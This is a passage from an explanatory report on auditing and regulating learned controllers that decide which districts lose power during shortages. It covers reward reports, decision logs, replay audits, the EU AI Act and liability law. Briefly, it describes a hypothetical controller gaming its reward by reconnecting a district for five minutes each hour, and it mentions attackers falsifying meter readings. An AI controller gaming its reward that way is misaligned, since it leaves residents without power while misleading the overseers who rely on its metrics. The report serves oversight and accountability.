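Something similar could happen with a learned controller. Suppose it proposes cutting off C for the third evening in a row, and the operator on duty has 90 seconds to approve. The screen shows line loads but not the previous evenings' cutoffs. The operator approves, and a resident who depends on a ventilator is harmed. An inquiry would find the operator's name on the approval in the log, but the operator couldn't explain why the controller had picked C again. The people who wrote the reward function and designed the screen would be better able to answer, but the approval makes it easier to overlook them.

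*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) adds that keeping a human in charge may do little for the people affected, and examines whether they have any opportunity to understand and question a decision. The residents of C have that opportunity with a decision approved in a control room only if they can find out about the approval and have someone to complain to.

One reply to Elish is that misplaced blame results from poor design, which organisations can correct by giving operators authority, time and information. The Three Mile Island commission called for control rooms that took more account of how people work. TenneT already gives its staff more authority when a problem is more urgent. According to Koster, they ask power stations to reduce output when a problem is developing and can pay those that refuse, while in an emergency they can order a reduction without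 consent. GridOptions gives them alternatives the evening before, so they have time to choose. In building management, *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) calls for manual overrides and explanations, and warns that staff will switch off a system they don't trust.

This reply works well for plans made a day ahead, but not for decisions that take less than a second. The people who approved the limits should answer for the results of those fast decisions, since nobody in the control room could have changed them. Decisions that allow the operator a few minutes are harder to classify. The operator needs a workable alternative as well as the right to refuse, because rejecting a plan to cut C doesn't end the shortage. Operators also need to know that the company won't punish them for a reasonable refusal that turns out badly.

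A grid company could test whether human approval works by planting harmful proposals in training exercises, under realistic time pressure, and counting how many its staff reject. If staff approve most of them, the company shouldn't count human approval as a safeguard, and it would be unfair to blame an individual for missing a harmful proposal during real operations.

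## Documenting and auditing a controller

Investigators looking into C's third evening without power would need to know what the designers trained the controller to do, what data the controller received that evening, and which other power cuts would have worked. The designers can write down their intentions in advance, but the grid operator has to record the rest while the controller runs, and someone outside the company has to test those records.

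### The six parts of a reward report

In their white paper, Gilbert and colleagues proposed reward reports for three audiences: trade and commerce regulators, standards-setting agencies, and civil society groups that study the unexpected effects of AI. They wanted outsiders to be able to audit design choices and contest them in court. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) then turned the idea into a six-part template in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*.

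1. System details: who runs the system, who wrote the report, how to contact them, and the dates during which this reward function applies.
2. Optimisation intent: the goal in ordinary words, why a learning system suits it better than a hand-written rule, and which measures the reward includes. Designers also list known cases of reward hacking and any "oversight metrics", which are measures they left out of the reward but think someone should watch.
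3. Institutional interface: whose job the system takes over, whom else it affects, whether it explains its decisions, and how people can contest them.
4. Implementation: how the designers calculate the reward, what the system observes and can do, which algorithm it uses, and how often they retrain it. They also record small engineering tricks that turned out to matter a lot.
5. Evaluation: how they tested the system, what happened when they changed the specification, and how well the tests predict its behaviour in service.
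6. System maintenance: how often they will revisit the report, which events trigger an earlier revision, and a log of every change with the reason for it.

The oversight metrics are probably the most useful entry for allocation decisions. They should include the number of minutes each district spends without power, because that count would expose the five-minute reconnection trick.

### Why a model card is not enough

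A datasheet describes a data set, including how people collected it and what biases it may contain. A model card describes a trained model and how it performed in tests. Both describe a single point in time, but a developer could issue a new model card after every update.

Gilbert and colleagues give three reasons why model cards would fall short. A series of updates can undo earlier work to reduce harm or share benefits more evenly, and no single card would show this. A model card also doesn't record why the designers chose machine learning or what evidence would change their minds. Finally, people may keep using the same interface without knowing that the model behind it has changed.

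Their argument rests on three kinds of feedback. Control feedback occurs when a controller responds to a loaded line without changing its policy. Behaviour feedback occurs when an operator retrains the policy, for example on data from last winter. Exogenous feedback occurs when the world outside the system adapts to it. In Los Gatos, California, for example, navigation apps sent drivers along a short cut that couldn't carry so many cars, and suburban roads jammed. On a grid, companies might go without backup generators to protect their supply, as in the data-centre example. An accurate model card for the controller could still miss this change, because it happened in the companies' behaviour. Designers can record it in the change log, which Gilbert and colleagues call the key difference from other kinds of documentation.

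### A specimen for the three districts

The entries below are invented. They describe a controller that shares six-hour shortages among A, B and C.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| System details | The grid operator runs the controller and a vendor trains it. The current version has been in service since February. |
| Optimisation intent | Share each shortage at the lowest total penalty. An hour off costs more the longer a district has already been off that week. Oversight metrics: minutes off per district, and registered ventilator users who lost power. |
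| Institutional interface | The controller replaces the control room's rota. Residents can complain to the operator and then to the regulator, which can order a return to the rota. |
| Implementation | The controller observes demand, line loading and the minutes each district has lost this week. It can switch only whole districts, so it can't spare a single home. |
| Evaluation | The vendor simulated 1,000 shortages. None included a failure of the gas supply. |
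| System maintenance | The operator reviews the report every six months, or sooner after a trigger. |

The designers would also record the rewards they considered. The figures here are for a week with a six-hour shortage every day, and the costs are based on a constant value of lost load.

| Reward | Hours off in A, B and C | Cost of lost supply | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant value per megawatt-hour | 0, 0 and 42 | $1.68 million | Rejected because C is off every time |
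| Rising penalty, reset at midnight | 0, 14 and 28 | $2.24 million | Used at first, then replaced |
| Rising penalty, counted over the week | 5, 12 and 25 | $2.96 million | In use |
| Heavy penalty for any difference in hours | 14, 14 and 14 | $4.48 million | Rejected because of its cost |

A council member could argue about this table without knowing what a discount factor is. The table also shows that the operator rejected an equal split and how much money that saved.

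The operator would have to revise the report early if a district lost power for more than 30 hours in a week, the owner of a power station changed a protection setting, or 200 residents of one district requested it. Gilbert and colleagues suggest similar triggers, such as a safety metric crossing a threshold or a demand from a group with the right to call for an audit. The change log might then read as follows.

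| Month | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| November | First version enters service, with a count that resets at midnight | Replaces the rota |
| January | The count runs for the whole week | 200 residents of C requested a review after a week in which A lost no supply |
| February | The program counts every minute off, not just unbroken hours | Engineers found the controller reconnecting C for five minutes in every hour |

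Such a report can contain only what its writers know, so it wouldn't have revealed the turbine setting behind South Australia's blackout.

There is little evidence that anyone has adopted the format. Gilbert and colleagues, who proposed it, wrote examples for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022; MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program; a film recommender; and a traffic-control project. Meta's designers helped with the BlenderBot 3 report, which covered matters such as how often Meta would retrain the chatbot, what output would make the company take it offline, and who could veto its operation. Gilbert and colleagues also keep a public collection of reports that others can add to, but no grid operator appears to have published one.

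### Collecting the logs

An auditor who wants to check the reward report against real shortages needs a log of every decision. The log should record what the controller observed, what it proposed, any change the runtime check or a person made to the proposal, and what the equipment did. It has to keep the observations as the controller received them, even if a meter was faulty, because otherwise a sensible response to a bad reading looks like a bad policy.

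Storage is not an obstacle to logging a controller's observations. Recording all 4,460 observations on the 118-substation test grid every five minutes produces about 1.3 million numbers a day, or less than four gigabytes a year.

Keeping track of versions is harder. Dvorackova (2026) explains in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* that AI behaviour is difficult to reproduce because it depends on data, configurations and other settings, and because models don't always give the same output. If the operator has retrained the policy since the shortage and overwritten the old one, the auditor can test only its successor, which might leave C on that evening. That result wouldn't show why the earlier version didn't.

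The remedy is to archive every version of the controller that has run equipment, along with its reward code, its runtime limits and the simulator used to train it. US power companies already have to manage changes to computer systems that can reach important grid equipment. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* warns that they may struggle to do this for AI models they update frequently.

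### Replaying a shortage

The auditor first feeds the logged observations to the archived policy. If the policy's outputs don't match the logged actions, either the log is incomplete or the operator has handed over the wrong version. A policy that chooses at random between close options won't always reproduce the logged actions without the original random seed, so the log should include it.

An auditor needs a simulator to find out what another rule would have done. If the other rule cuts power to B at six o'clock instead of C, the recorded data no longer apply from then on. C's heaters have stayed on, so C doesn't draw a surge of power when its outage would have ended, and different lines become heavily loaded. Before relying on the simulator, the auditor should replay the operator's actual decisions in it and compare the predicted line flows with the recorded ones. A close match is evidence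 only for the conditions that occurred, so a simulator that is accurate on mild evenings can still be wrong about an ice storm.

The natural comparison for a controller is the rule it replaced. Suppose C's residents complain after a winter with nine six-hour shortages on separate days, and the operator was using the version whose count resets at midnight. The auditor replays all nine shortages under that version, under the old rota, and under a reward whose count runs all winter.

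| Rule | Hours off in A | In B | In C | Cost of lost supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller in use | 0 | 18 | 36 | $2.88 million |
| Old rota | 18 | 18 | 18 | $5.76 million |
| Count runs all winter | 6 | 16 | 32 | $3.76 million |

The controller halved the cost of the rota, but C was off for twice as long as it would have been under the rota. Vendors and residents could each cite only the result that supports their case, so the auditor has good reason to publish the whole table.

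### Who bore the cuts

To find out which groups lost most, the auditor has to connect switches to people. Suppose the three districts have equal populations, and a minority group makes up 10% of residents in A, 30% in B and 60% in C. Over the winter, members of that group lost an average of

(10 × 0 + 30 × 18 + 60 × 36) ÷ 100 = 27 hours

while everyone else lost an average of 13.5. Under the rota, both figures would have been 18. Everyone within a district lost the same hours, so the gap comes entirely from where people live, although the controller never observed anyone's ethnicity.

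This step is harder on a real grid. Circuits cross census boundaries, as the Texas study found, so the auditor has to estimate who lives on each one unless the utility supplies customer addresses.

Need is harder to measure than location. Utilities keep registers of medically vulnerable customers, but these list only the people who signed up. A health agency could match addresses against its own records and give the auditor only the totals for each circuit, which would keep medical details from the utility. The agency would need legal permission to do this.

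### Chance and the limits of the network

C's 36 hours could in principle be bad luck. If a lottery had drawn one of the three districts afresh in each of the 54 hours, C would have lost 36 hours or more in fewer than one winter in a million. If the lottery had instead drawn one district each evening and left it off for all six hours, C would have lost that much in about 4% of winters. An auditor who treats every hour as a separate draw when districts are chosen by the evening can therefore badly overstate the evidence against bad luck.

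The replay is conclusive for this controller because the archived policy takes four hours from C every evening. Statistics matter more in a city with hundreds of circuits, where the auditor wants to know whether minority areas did worse than others. A common method is to shuffle the outage records among comparable circuits thousands of times and count how often the gap between minority areas and others is at least as large as the real one. Circuits that share a substation tend to fail together, so the auditor should shuffle their records as a block.

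A gap too large to be chance may still result from the network's physical limits. For each hour, the auditor can use the simulator to find every cut that would have kept the grid safe. Suppose that in 24 of the 54 hours, a line was at capacity and only cutting C would have helped. C then had to lose at least 24 hours, and an even split of the other 30 would have taken 15 each from A and B. C actually lost 36 hours, 18 more than an equal share. The network accounts for six of those 18 hours, and the specification accounts for the other 12. Sparing C those 12 hours would have raised the cost of lost supply from $2.88 million to $5.16 million. The auditor can report the added cost, but whoever has authority over the order of priority should decide whether to pay it.

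"Necessary" also depends on what the auditor treats as fixed. If one new switch would have relieved the full line, C's 24 hours were unavoidable that winter, but installing the switch could prevent a repeat the next winter. An auditor who considers only the actions on the controller's list would miss this.

Secrecy also does the most damage here, because the test needs a full model of the network, which operators treat as confidential. Mondaq recommends nondisclosure agreements, separate storage and limits on use when power companies share operating data with AI vendors. The same terms could cover an auditor, but they won't help if the vendor owns the only simulator that works with the controller and refuses to let anyone else run it.

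An audit of a controller's behaviour last winter may be a poor guide to its behaviour this winter. Owens, who founded the energy and AI platform AIxEnergy, wants grid AI to undergo drift detection as well as validation and behaviour audits. Drift here means a shift in conditions away from those the system learned from. If a data centre opens in C and raises its demand from 10 megawatts to 16, the policy is operating in conditions it wasn't trained on, even though its code has not changed. An operator can detect this easily by comparing each week's observations with the range in the training data.

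### Explaining a single decision

Residents may care more about why C lost power on a particular night than about a winter's averages. The most direct way for an auditor to find out is to change one input and rerun the policy. If C stays on when the auditor lowers the loading of a nearby line from 99% to 90%, the line's loading affected the decision. But inputs interact, so changing them one at a time can mislead.

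A method called SHAP deals with interactions by averaging. Suppose the policy cuts C 40% of the time on average. When the nearby line is almost full, that rises to 70%. When C has already been off for three hours, it falls to 30%. When both are true, as they were on the night in question, it is 50%. The line adds 30 points if the auditor considers it first and 20 if the auditor considers it after the hours off, so SHAP credits it with 25. In the same way, the hours off get −10 or −20, which averages to −15. The parts add up:

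40 + 25 − 15 = 50.

A program can't try every order of thousands of inputs, so it has to approximate. A related method, LIME, makes small random changes to the inputs behind one decision and fits a simple formula to the results.

In Help Net Security's *AI got it wrong with high confidence. Now what?* (2026), Christian Debes, head of data analytics and AI at SPRYFOX, lists both methods among the tools for investigating a confident wrong answer. Debes adds that most teams log the error and move on because the model is usually right.

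A particular weakness of these methods for a grid policy is that they can rank only the inputs the controller has. If the designers left out ventilators, they won't appear in any ranking, and a score for "demand in C" doesn't show that the demand figure is low because C's residents are poor. Another option is to train a small decision tree to imitate the policy, since people can read a tree. Even if the tree agrees with the policy in 95% of simulated cases, the other 5% could include most of the severe shortages.

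After-the-fact explanations can also be plausible but false. The Czech news site Centrum.cz's *Autonomní auto podivně zabrzdilo u kuželu* describes a study in *Nature* by researchers from MIT and the self-driving car company Motional. They put a layer of human concepts, such as "close to a cyclist", between a car's neural network and its final choice of path, so that the path depends directly on those concepts. The car kept stopping near a traffic cone. Observers blamed the cone, but the layer showed that the car was reacting to a stopped vehicle that wasn't there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped again.

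In another test, the car stopped safely for a cyclist, but the cyclist concept was barely active. Further analysis found that the main planner had chosen a path that would have hit the cyclist. A separate backup system had stopped the car. A runtime check on a grid could hide a bad policy in the same way if the operator logged only what the equipment did.

A grid controller could have a similar layer, with concepts such as "line near its limit" or "district off too long". The designers would still choose the concepts, so they could leave out the same things they left out of the observations.

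Researchers have rarely tested whether explanations help people. According to *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima*, an article on the Croatian technology site Bug, a team at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reviewed 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that only 126, or 0.7%, supported their claims with tests on people. The team had expected 30% to 40%. So for an audit, the replayed table of hours is better evidence than any explanation of one night's cut.

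### What regulators have asked for

Few utilities seem ready for such an audit. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who says most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is only one person's judgement, but it is consistent with US regulators' steps so far, which mostly aim to find out what utilities are using.

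New York has gone furthest. On 17 September 2026, its Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies for managing it. The order calls for an inventory, although a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* described it as an audit. The first reports were due within 60 days, in mid-November, and WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) reports that utilities must file new ones twice a year. The commission's definition of AI covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people, so it would include a learned controller.

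The commission plans to compare the utilities' procedures with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI and use what it learns to decide on future rules. This is a reasonable start, because a regulator can't audit a system it doesn't know exists. But a utility could have excellent procedures and still cut service to the same street every afternoon. Nothing in the published accounts of the order suggests that utilities must hand over decision logs or figures on who bore the cuts.

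Other states are at a similar or earlier stage. Arizona's regulator has asked utilities how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning, and according to Mondaq it was the only state commission with a formal examination under way in August. In October, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned their state's regulator for an inquiry. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that they want details of each system, its outside vendors and the level of human oversight. The answers on oversight would be especially useful if they included how often staff reject the system's proposals.

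New York already has a stronger tool for overseeing ordinary utility management. State law lets the commission audit larger utilities every five years, according to Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Public Service Commission to audit NYSEG, Rochester Gas and Electric* (2023). An audit of NYSEG and Rochester Gas and Electric began in 2016 and produced 81 recommendations in early 2019, and the companies had carried out all of them by March 2023. The commission chose an outside consultancy for the next audit in September 2023 and released the audit's findings in May 2025. The Evening Sun's *NYSEG And RG&E Audit Alleges Multiple Violations* (2025) reports that the consultancy found, among other things, that the companies had broken rules on reporting emergency response times.

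This process has much of what a controller audit would need, including an auditor the company didn't choose and a regulator that follows up, but it is far too slow. A utility that retrained its controller every month would go through about 20 versions between the choice of auditor and the published findings. A regulator could instead keep an auditor on standby to replay a few shortages within weeks.

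### What market monitors already do

Wholesale electricity markets come closer to that model. Each US regional market has a market monitor, which may be an outside firm or a separate unit inside the grid operator. Monitors have access to confidential bids, study how the market software turns them into prices, publish regular reports, and refer suspected misconduct to FERC.

Several markets also test suspicious offers with a form of replay. Suppose a power station that normally offers electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour offers it at $200 when nearby lines are full. The software recalculates the market price using the $40 offer. If the price falls from $190 to $70, the high offer was raising it, and the operator can replace that offer with the lower one. If the price hardly changes, the high offer stands.

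This works because people have agreed in advance on roughly what the power station's offer should be, based on its costs or its past offers. An auditor of load shedding has no such benchmark until somebody with authority sets the order of priority. The auditor can use the rota as a substitute, but it only records what used to happen.

Mondaq notes that FERC's enforcement staff monitor algorithmic behaviour in organised markets, and that generators using similar AI models could face allegations of collusion even if they never intended to collude. It advises generators to keep audit trails. A program that bids on behalf of a power station may get more outside attention than one that chooses whose solar panels to curtail, since market monitors cover wholesale trading and leave local networks to state regulators.

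Monitors can also only question and judge, so somebody else has to impose any consequences. For example, PJM's monitor brought a complaint about data centres to FERC, but it failed.

### Whether paperwork replaces scrutiny

Companies can fill in templates without anyone learning much. Debes worries that the EU's AI Act will produce "compliance theater". Mint's opinion column *Don't ask AI to explain itself* claims that most AI labs now have AI models write the model cards meant to explain them, and that the results are designed to sound like explanations. A vendor could easily produce a reward report the same way. The template also makes the designers responsible for updating the report, and they have the most reason to make the system look good.

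The objection is strong against reports that only describe, but weaker if reports must contain predictions that can fail. The specimen predicts that, in a week of daily shortages, A will lose 5 hours, B will lose 12 and C will lose 25. If the logged losses are 0, 14 and 28, either the report is wrong or the operator is running a different version, and the regulator has a specific discrepancy to investigate. Each year, a regulator could pick a handful of entries at random, have an auditor replay them, and fine companies for false ones. Short reports would help, because a detail like the midnight reset is easy to hide in a 200-page document.

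Small utilities may not have anyone who can write such a report, let alone replay a shortage. They could share an auditor, or the regulator could let them keep a fixed rota, which requires far less explanation.

### What to keep secret

Disclosing some of the material in a full audit would help attackers. With a detailed network model, an attacker could work out which meter readings to falsify to make the controller disconnect a particular area. But keeping the policy itself secret gives less protection than it might seem, because the simulated measurement attacks described earlier worked without any knowledge of the neural networks.

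Regulators and auditors should see different material from the public. They need the network model, the archived policies and the raw logs, under confidentiality rules. The public needs a plain-language description of the reward, the rejected alternatives, the change log, and the hours of service each district lost. Publishing the reward may tempt customers to game it, but using measured inputs is a better response to that risk than hiding the formula.

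Even burden figures could help an attacker if they were published for every circuit, because the circuits that never lose power would point to the hospitals, water works and control centres. Publishing totals for larger areas at the end of each season avoids most of that risk and would give an attacker little information that residents couldn't report themselves.

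## What the law requires and who answers for harm

An auditor can calculate how many hours district C went without power because of the specification, but can't order the operator to change it or to compensate the residents. Regulators and courts can, if the law gives them grounds. Some laws impose duties before and during a controller's use, while others apply only after somebody has been harmed.

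### What counts as high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) lists three conditions an infrastructure system must meet to be classed this way. It must be intended as a safety component. It must help to run digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. And the organisation using it must have been designated a critical entity by its government under a separate EU directive. These uses do not include setting fishing quotas. "Water" covers drinking water and waste water, so a program that shares a reservoir among farms would probably fall outside too.

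Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Programs used solely for non-safety purposes, such as optimisation or convenience, qualify only if their failure would endanger health and safety.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) came out in May, before that amendment. They sort examples as follows, assuming that a critical entity uses the system.

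| System | High-risk? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
| Controls traffic and can give some road users priority | Yes | A malfunction could cause crashes or block ambulances |
| Analyses traffic flow but changes nothing itself | No | It only provides insights |
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution or shutdowns | Yes | It supports critical functions |
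| Detects anomalies for a human operator to check | No | It has no direct safety function |
| Warns the control room of a likely outage | No | The operator decides what to do |
| Forecasts demand to optimise the grid | No | Other systems handle safety |
| Forecasts imbalances every 15 minutes | No | The link to any harm is indirect |

The Commission classes the traffic controller as high-risk because it could malfunction. In its reasoning, the Commission does not treat it as a problem if a controller that works perfectly makes the same side-road driver wait two minutes every morning. The two anomaly detectors are hard to tell apart. The Commission does not class the imbalance forecast as high-risk, even though it accepts that an error could affect grid stability and even supply.

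A learned controller that sheds load to stop the frequency collapsing would almost certainly be high-risk, since its purpose is to prevent damage. An assistant that gives control-room staff suggested switching plans probably would not be. An operator can therefore reduce its legal duties by requiring a person to approve the program's actions, even if that person approves nearly all of them.

The difficult case is a controller that only chooses which customers to cut, after another program has decided how much load to shed. The operator could argue that this is optimisation and falls outside the May draft, which covers only systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. A resident could reply that an error might leave someone's ventilator without power for days, and the July amendment supports this argument because it also covers systems whose failure endangers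 people. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, another law firm's analysis, notes that this second test can capture systems that seem unrelated to safety.

Even the second test requires a failure. The controller that left C off for 36 hours in a winter did what its designers had specified, so it would be hard to call the result a malfunction. The Commission also excludes components designed solely to prevent non-physical harm, such as the infringement of rights. Stopping one district from bearing every cut would therefore not be enough to make a module a safety component.

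The Commission would also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm, so a vendor could argue that a runtime check makes the controller behind it less critical. But a check that only compares numbers with fixed limits may be too simple to count as AI. If so, and if the vendor's argument succeeded, neither program would be high-risk.

The final guidelines should appear by the end of 2026, according to the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector*. They won't be binding, but Jones Day expects national authorities to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026).

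### Duties from December 2027

The provider of a high-risk controller, usually the vendor, has to manage its risks, document its design, test its accuracy and robustness, and build in logging and human oversight. If a system keeps learning in use, the provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs distort its future inputs, a requirement that is especially relevant to reinforcement learning (RL). Such distortion could happen on the Pakistani feeders, where outages hide part of the demand.

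The provider of an infrastructure system checks its own compliance, with no outside assessor. The organisation using the system must keep its logs for at least six months, so if a resident complains in August about an outage the previous November, the logs may already have been deleted. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but they go to the state, not to the people harmed.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies had by then published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

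A controller already in use on that date is exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly. One intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Any other controller installed in November 2027 might stay outside the high-risk rules for as long as its operator avoids a significant redesign. It's unclear whether retraining the policy on last winter's data would count as a significant redesign.

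### What a disconnected household can ask for

The Act gives people affected by high-risk systems two protections that would suit C's residents, but neither covers infrastructure. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The assessment must identify the groups likely to be affected and the arrangements for complaints. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives people the right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation of a decision that significantly affects them. Both articles expressly exclude the infrastructure category, and the July amendment didn't change that.

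Under the Act, a bank that uses a high-risk system to refuse someone a loan owes that person an explanation, but a grid operator that uses one to leave someone without heating does not. Lawmakers probably saw infrastructure as a matter of physical safety, which engineers can protect without explaining each decision to the public. That reasoning makes sense for a pressure sensor in a water main, but much less for a program that ranks customers.

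Data-protection law may fill part of the gap. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out that the Act's right to an explanation applies only where the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't already provide one. AlgoSoc derives the GDPR right from the regulation's rules on significant decisions made about a person without human involvement. Those rules might cover a program that curtails one home's solar panels based on that home's meter readings. They probably wouldn't cover a control system that switches off a whole district based only on its total demand, because it uses no personal data.

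Residents can still complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded Issue 15* explains. The authority must take complaints into account but need not rule on each one. Bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain documents about a system through that authority, and they may have staff who can understand them.

Providers must also report serious incidents. According to the law firm Freshfields, these include death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An operator might argue that an outage is reversible because it can restore power. But companies in infrastructure sectors already report disruptions under other rules, so the Commission's 2025 draft guidance on incidents concentrates on rights. A&O Shearman's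 *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) cites the guidance's example of an AI system that manages power supply and discriminates against low-income areas. The provider would have to report this discrimination.

This example doesn't fit easily with the classification guidelines. Discrimination alone doesn't make a system high-risk, and providers only have to report incidents involving high-risk systems. If the controller counts as an optimisation tool, nobody has to report that it keeps choosing the poorest district. Residents may not be able to find out which rules apply, because companies don't have to tell vendors that they are critical entities.

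### Older rules about unequal treatment

Utility law is often more useful to residents because it applies to the allocation whatever software produced it. Article 13 of the EU's Electricity Regulation (2019/943) covers redispatch, which includes curtailment and changes to customers' load. Grid operators must choose whom to redispatch using objective, transparent and non-discriminatory criteria. They should normally pay volunteers through a market, and may impose cuts only in specified cases, such as when no market-based option is available.

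The article also bars operators from cutting a household's solar output below what the household itself uses, unless nothing else would keep the network secure. This would count against the "same cut" rule described earlier, under which a house had to buy electricity while its own panels were held back.

An operator that imposes a cut on a producer must normally pay at least the producer's lost market revenue or extra costs, whichever is higher. In the example of two houses on one cable, the far house lost 1.5 kilowatts. If this lasted four hours and the market price was €60 per megawatt-hour, the minimum payment would be 36 cents. Few people would go to court over that, even if it happened on a hundred days a year. A producer that accepted a connection without guaranteed access to the grid gets no compensation.

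Operators must report to regulators how much energy they redispatched and from which types of generator. These reports wouldn't show that every cut had fallen on the same house. The owner would have to prove a pattern from other people's records, which is harder with a learned controller because it may have no written selection rule to challenge.

EU law on racial discrimination can make a claim easier to prove. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice considered a case about CHEZ, a Bulgarian utility that had mounted electricity meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district and at less than two metres elsewhere. A shopkeeper who wasn't Roma complained because the practice affected her too. The court held that she could rely on the law, and that facts suggesting discrimination shift the burden of proof to the utility.

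If C had a large ethnic minority, a table of outage hours by district might be enough to shift that burden. The operator would then have to show that its rule pursued a legitimate aim and that a less harmful rule would not have achieved it. It couldn't just reply that the controller had no data on anyone's ethnicity. The directive does little for a district that is poor but ethnically mixed, because it covers race and ethnic origin but not income.

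In the United States, the Federal Power Act forbids "undue" preference in interstate transmission and wholesale sales. State laws set similar limits on service to homes and businesses. A claimant has to show that the operator treated similarly placed customers differently, and the operator can then offer a reason. In the winter with nine shortages, C lost 36 hours of power and A lost none, but an even rota would have doubled the cost of lost supply. A commission could accept that saving as a reason for some difference in treatment and still find that a difference this large was undue.

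FERC used this law against PJM's data-centre plan. Customers could argue about the priority in that plan because PJM had written it down. With a learned policy, they would first have to infer the priority from logs or simulations.

FERC also requires operators to file practices that significantly affect rates or service. Arguably, a reward function that ranks customers is such a practice and needs approval before the operator uses it. The reward function is short enough to file. Filing the policy's weights would add little because they are unreadable, so the operator would also need to predict how many hours of service each area would lose, as in a reward report.

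### Montana's law and official guidance

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 is a rare state law written for AI that controls critical infrastructure. The organisation using such a system must develop a reasonable risk-management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as that of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The policy is due after deployment, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply. The law doesn't cover who loses supply, so an operator could have a sound policy on cyberattacks and faulty sensors even if its controller cut off the same district every evening.

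NIST's framework is voluntary. It recommends that organisations consider harmful bias along with safety and reliability, but doesn't define a fair division of electricity. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from several countries, including the US and Britain, published principles for using AI in industrial control systems. They recommend keeping people in charge and providing a way to fall back to safe operation. Ofgem's 2025 guidance on ethical AI in energy goes further by including fairness to consumers among its goals, but it adds no legal duties.

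Guidance can still matter in court. A claimant can use it as evidence of what a careful operator would have done, and an operator can use it to show that it followed accepted practice.

NERC's standards are binding but barely address AI. An AI controller that replaced frequency relays would still have to shed the required share of load at each threshold. Customers would have the same protection against grid collapse as before, but the standard would still not specify which of them lost power.

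### One family's negligence claim

Suppose that a January shortage lasts 72 hours and one of three districts must be off at all times. The program that counts outage hours has crashed, so the controller always receives a zero for district C. C therefore ranks as the best district to cut every hour, and the controller leaves it off for all three days. An even rotation in four-hour turns would have left each district off for a total of 24 hours.

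In one home in C, the pipes freeze and burst, causing $18,000 of damage. The family also loses $400 of food and $900 in wages, and a grandmother goes to hospital with hypothermia.

To win a negligence claim, the family has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused harm that the law compensates.

Establishing that a company owed the injured person a duty of care can itself be a serious obstacle. During New York's 1977 blackout, a tenant named Julius Strauss fell on the dark basement stairs of his building. He had a contract with the utility for his flat, but the landlord held the one for the stairs. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court ruled that the utility owed Strauss no duty for the fall, partly because the court feared unlimited claims from a city-wide blackout. In 2023, a Texas appeals court decided that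 wholesale power generators owed no duty to households that lost supply in the 2021 storm. A software vendor has an even weaker link to the household, since its only contract may be with the grid operator.

To judge whether someone took reasonable care, some American courts compare the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. The judge Learned Hand wrote this as a formula in 1947, under which a failure to take a precaution is careless if

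B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. An alarm that sounds when any district has been off for 12 hours might cost $30,000 a year. If the chance of such a failure is 2% a year and the loss across C would be $5 million, the expected loss is $100,000, so leaving out the alarm was careless.

The formula is easy to apply once the family knows that the counter crashed. To find that out, they need the logs, an expert who can read them, and possibly the vendor's simulator. The lawyers then have to decide whose carelessness to blame, and each party can blame the others. The vendor wrote the counter, the operator accepted a controller without an alarm, and control-room staff may have approved the cuts.

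Courts generally require only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, so an operator can be liable even if nobody could have predicted what a neural network would do with a missing count. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), post office workers left an open manhole unattended among paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an unexpected explosion burned him. Britain's highest court held the workers' employer liable because burns from the lamps were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. Frozen pipes and hypothermia are likewise foreseeable results of a long winter outage, however the controller came to select C.

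Causation is probably harder to prove. C had to lose power for some hours anyway, so the family must show that proper operation would have prevented the damage. If the pipes froze after 20 hours without heat, rotating the outages in four-hour turns would probably have saved them. If a congested line meant that C had to be off for 60 of the 72 hours, the pipes might have frozen anyway. Only a simulation of the grid can show how long C had to be off, and the defendants may own the only good model.

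### Limits on what utilities pay

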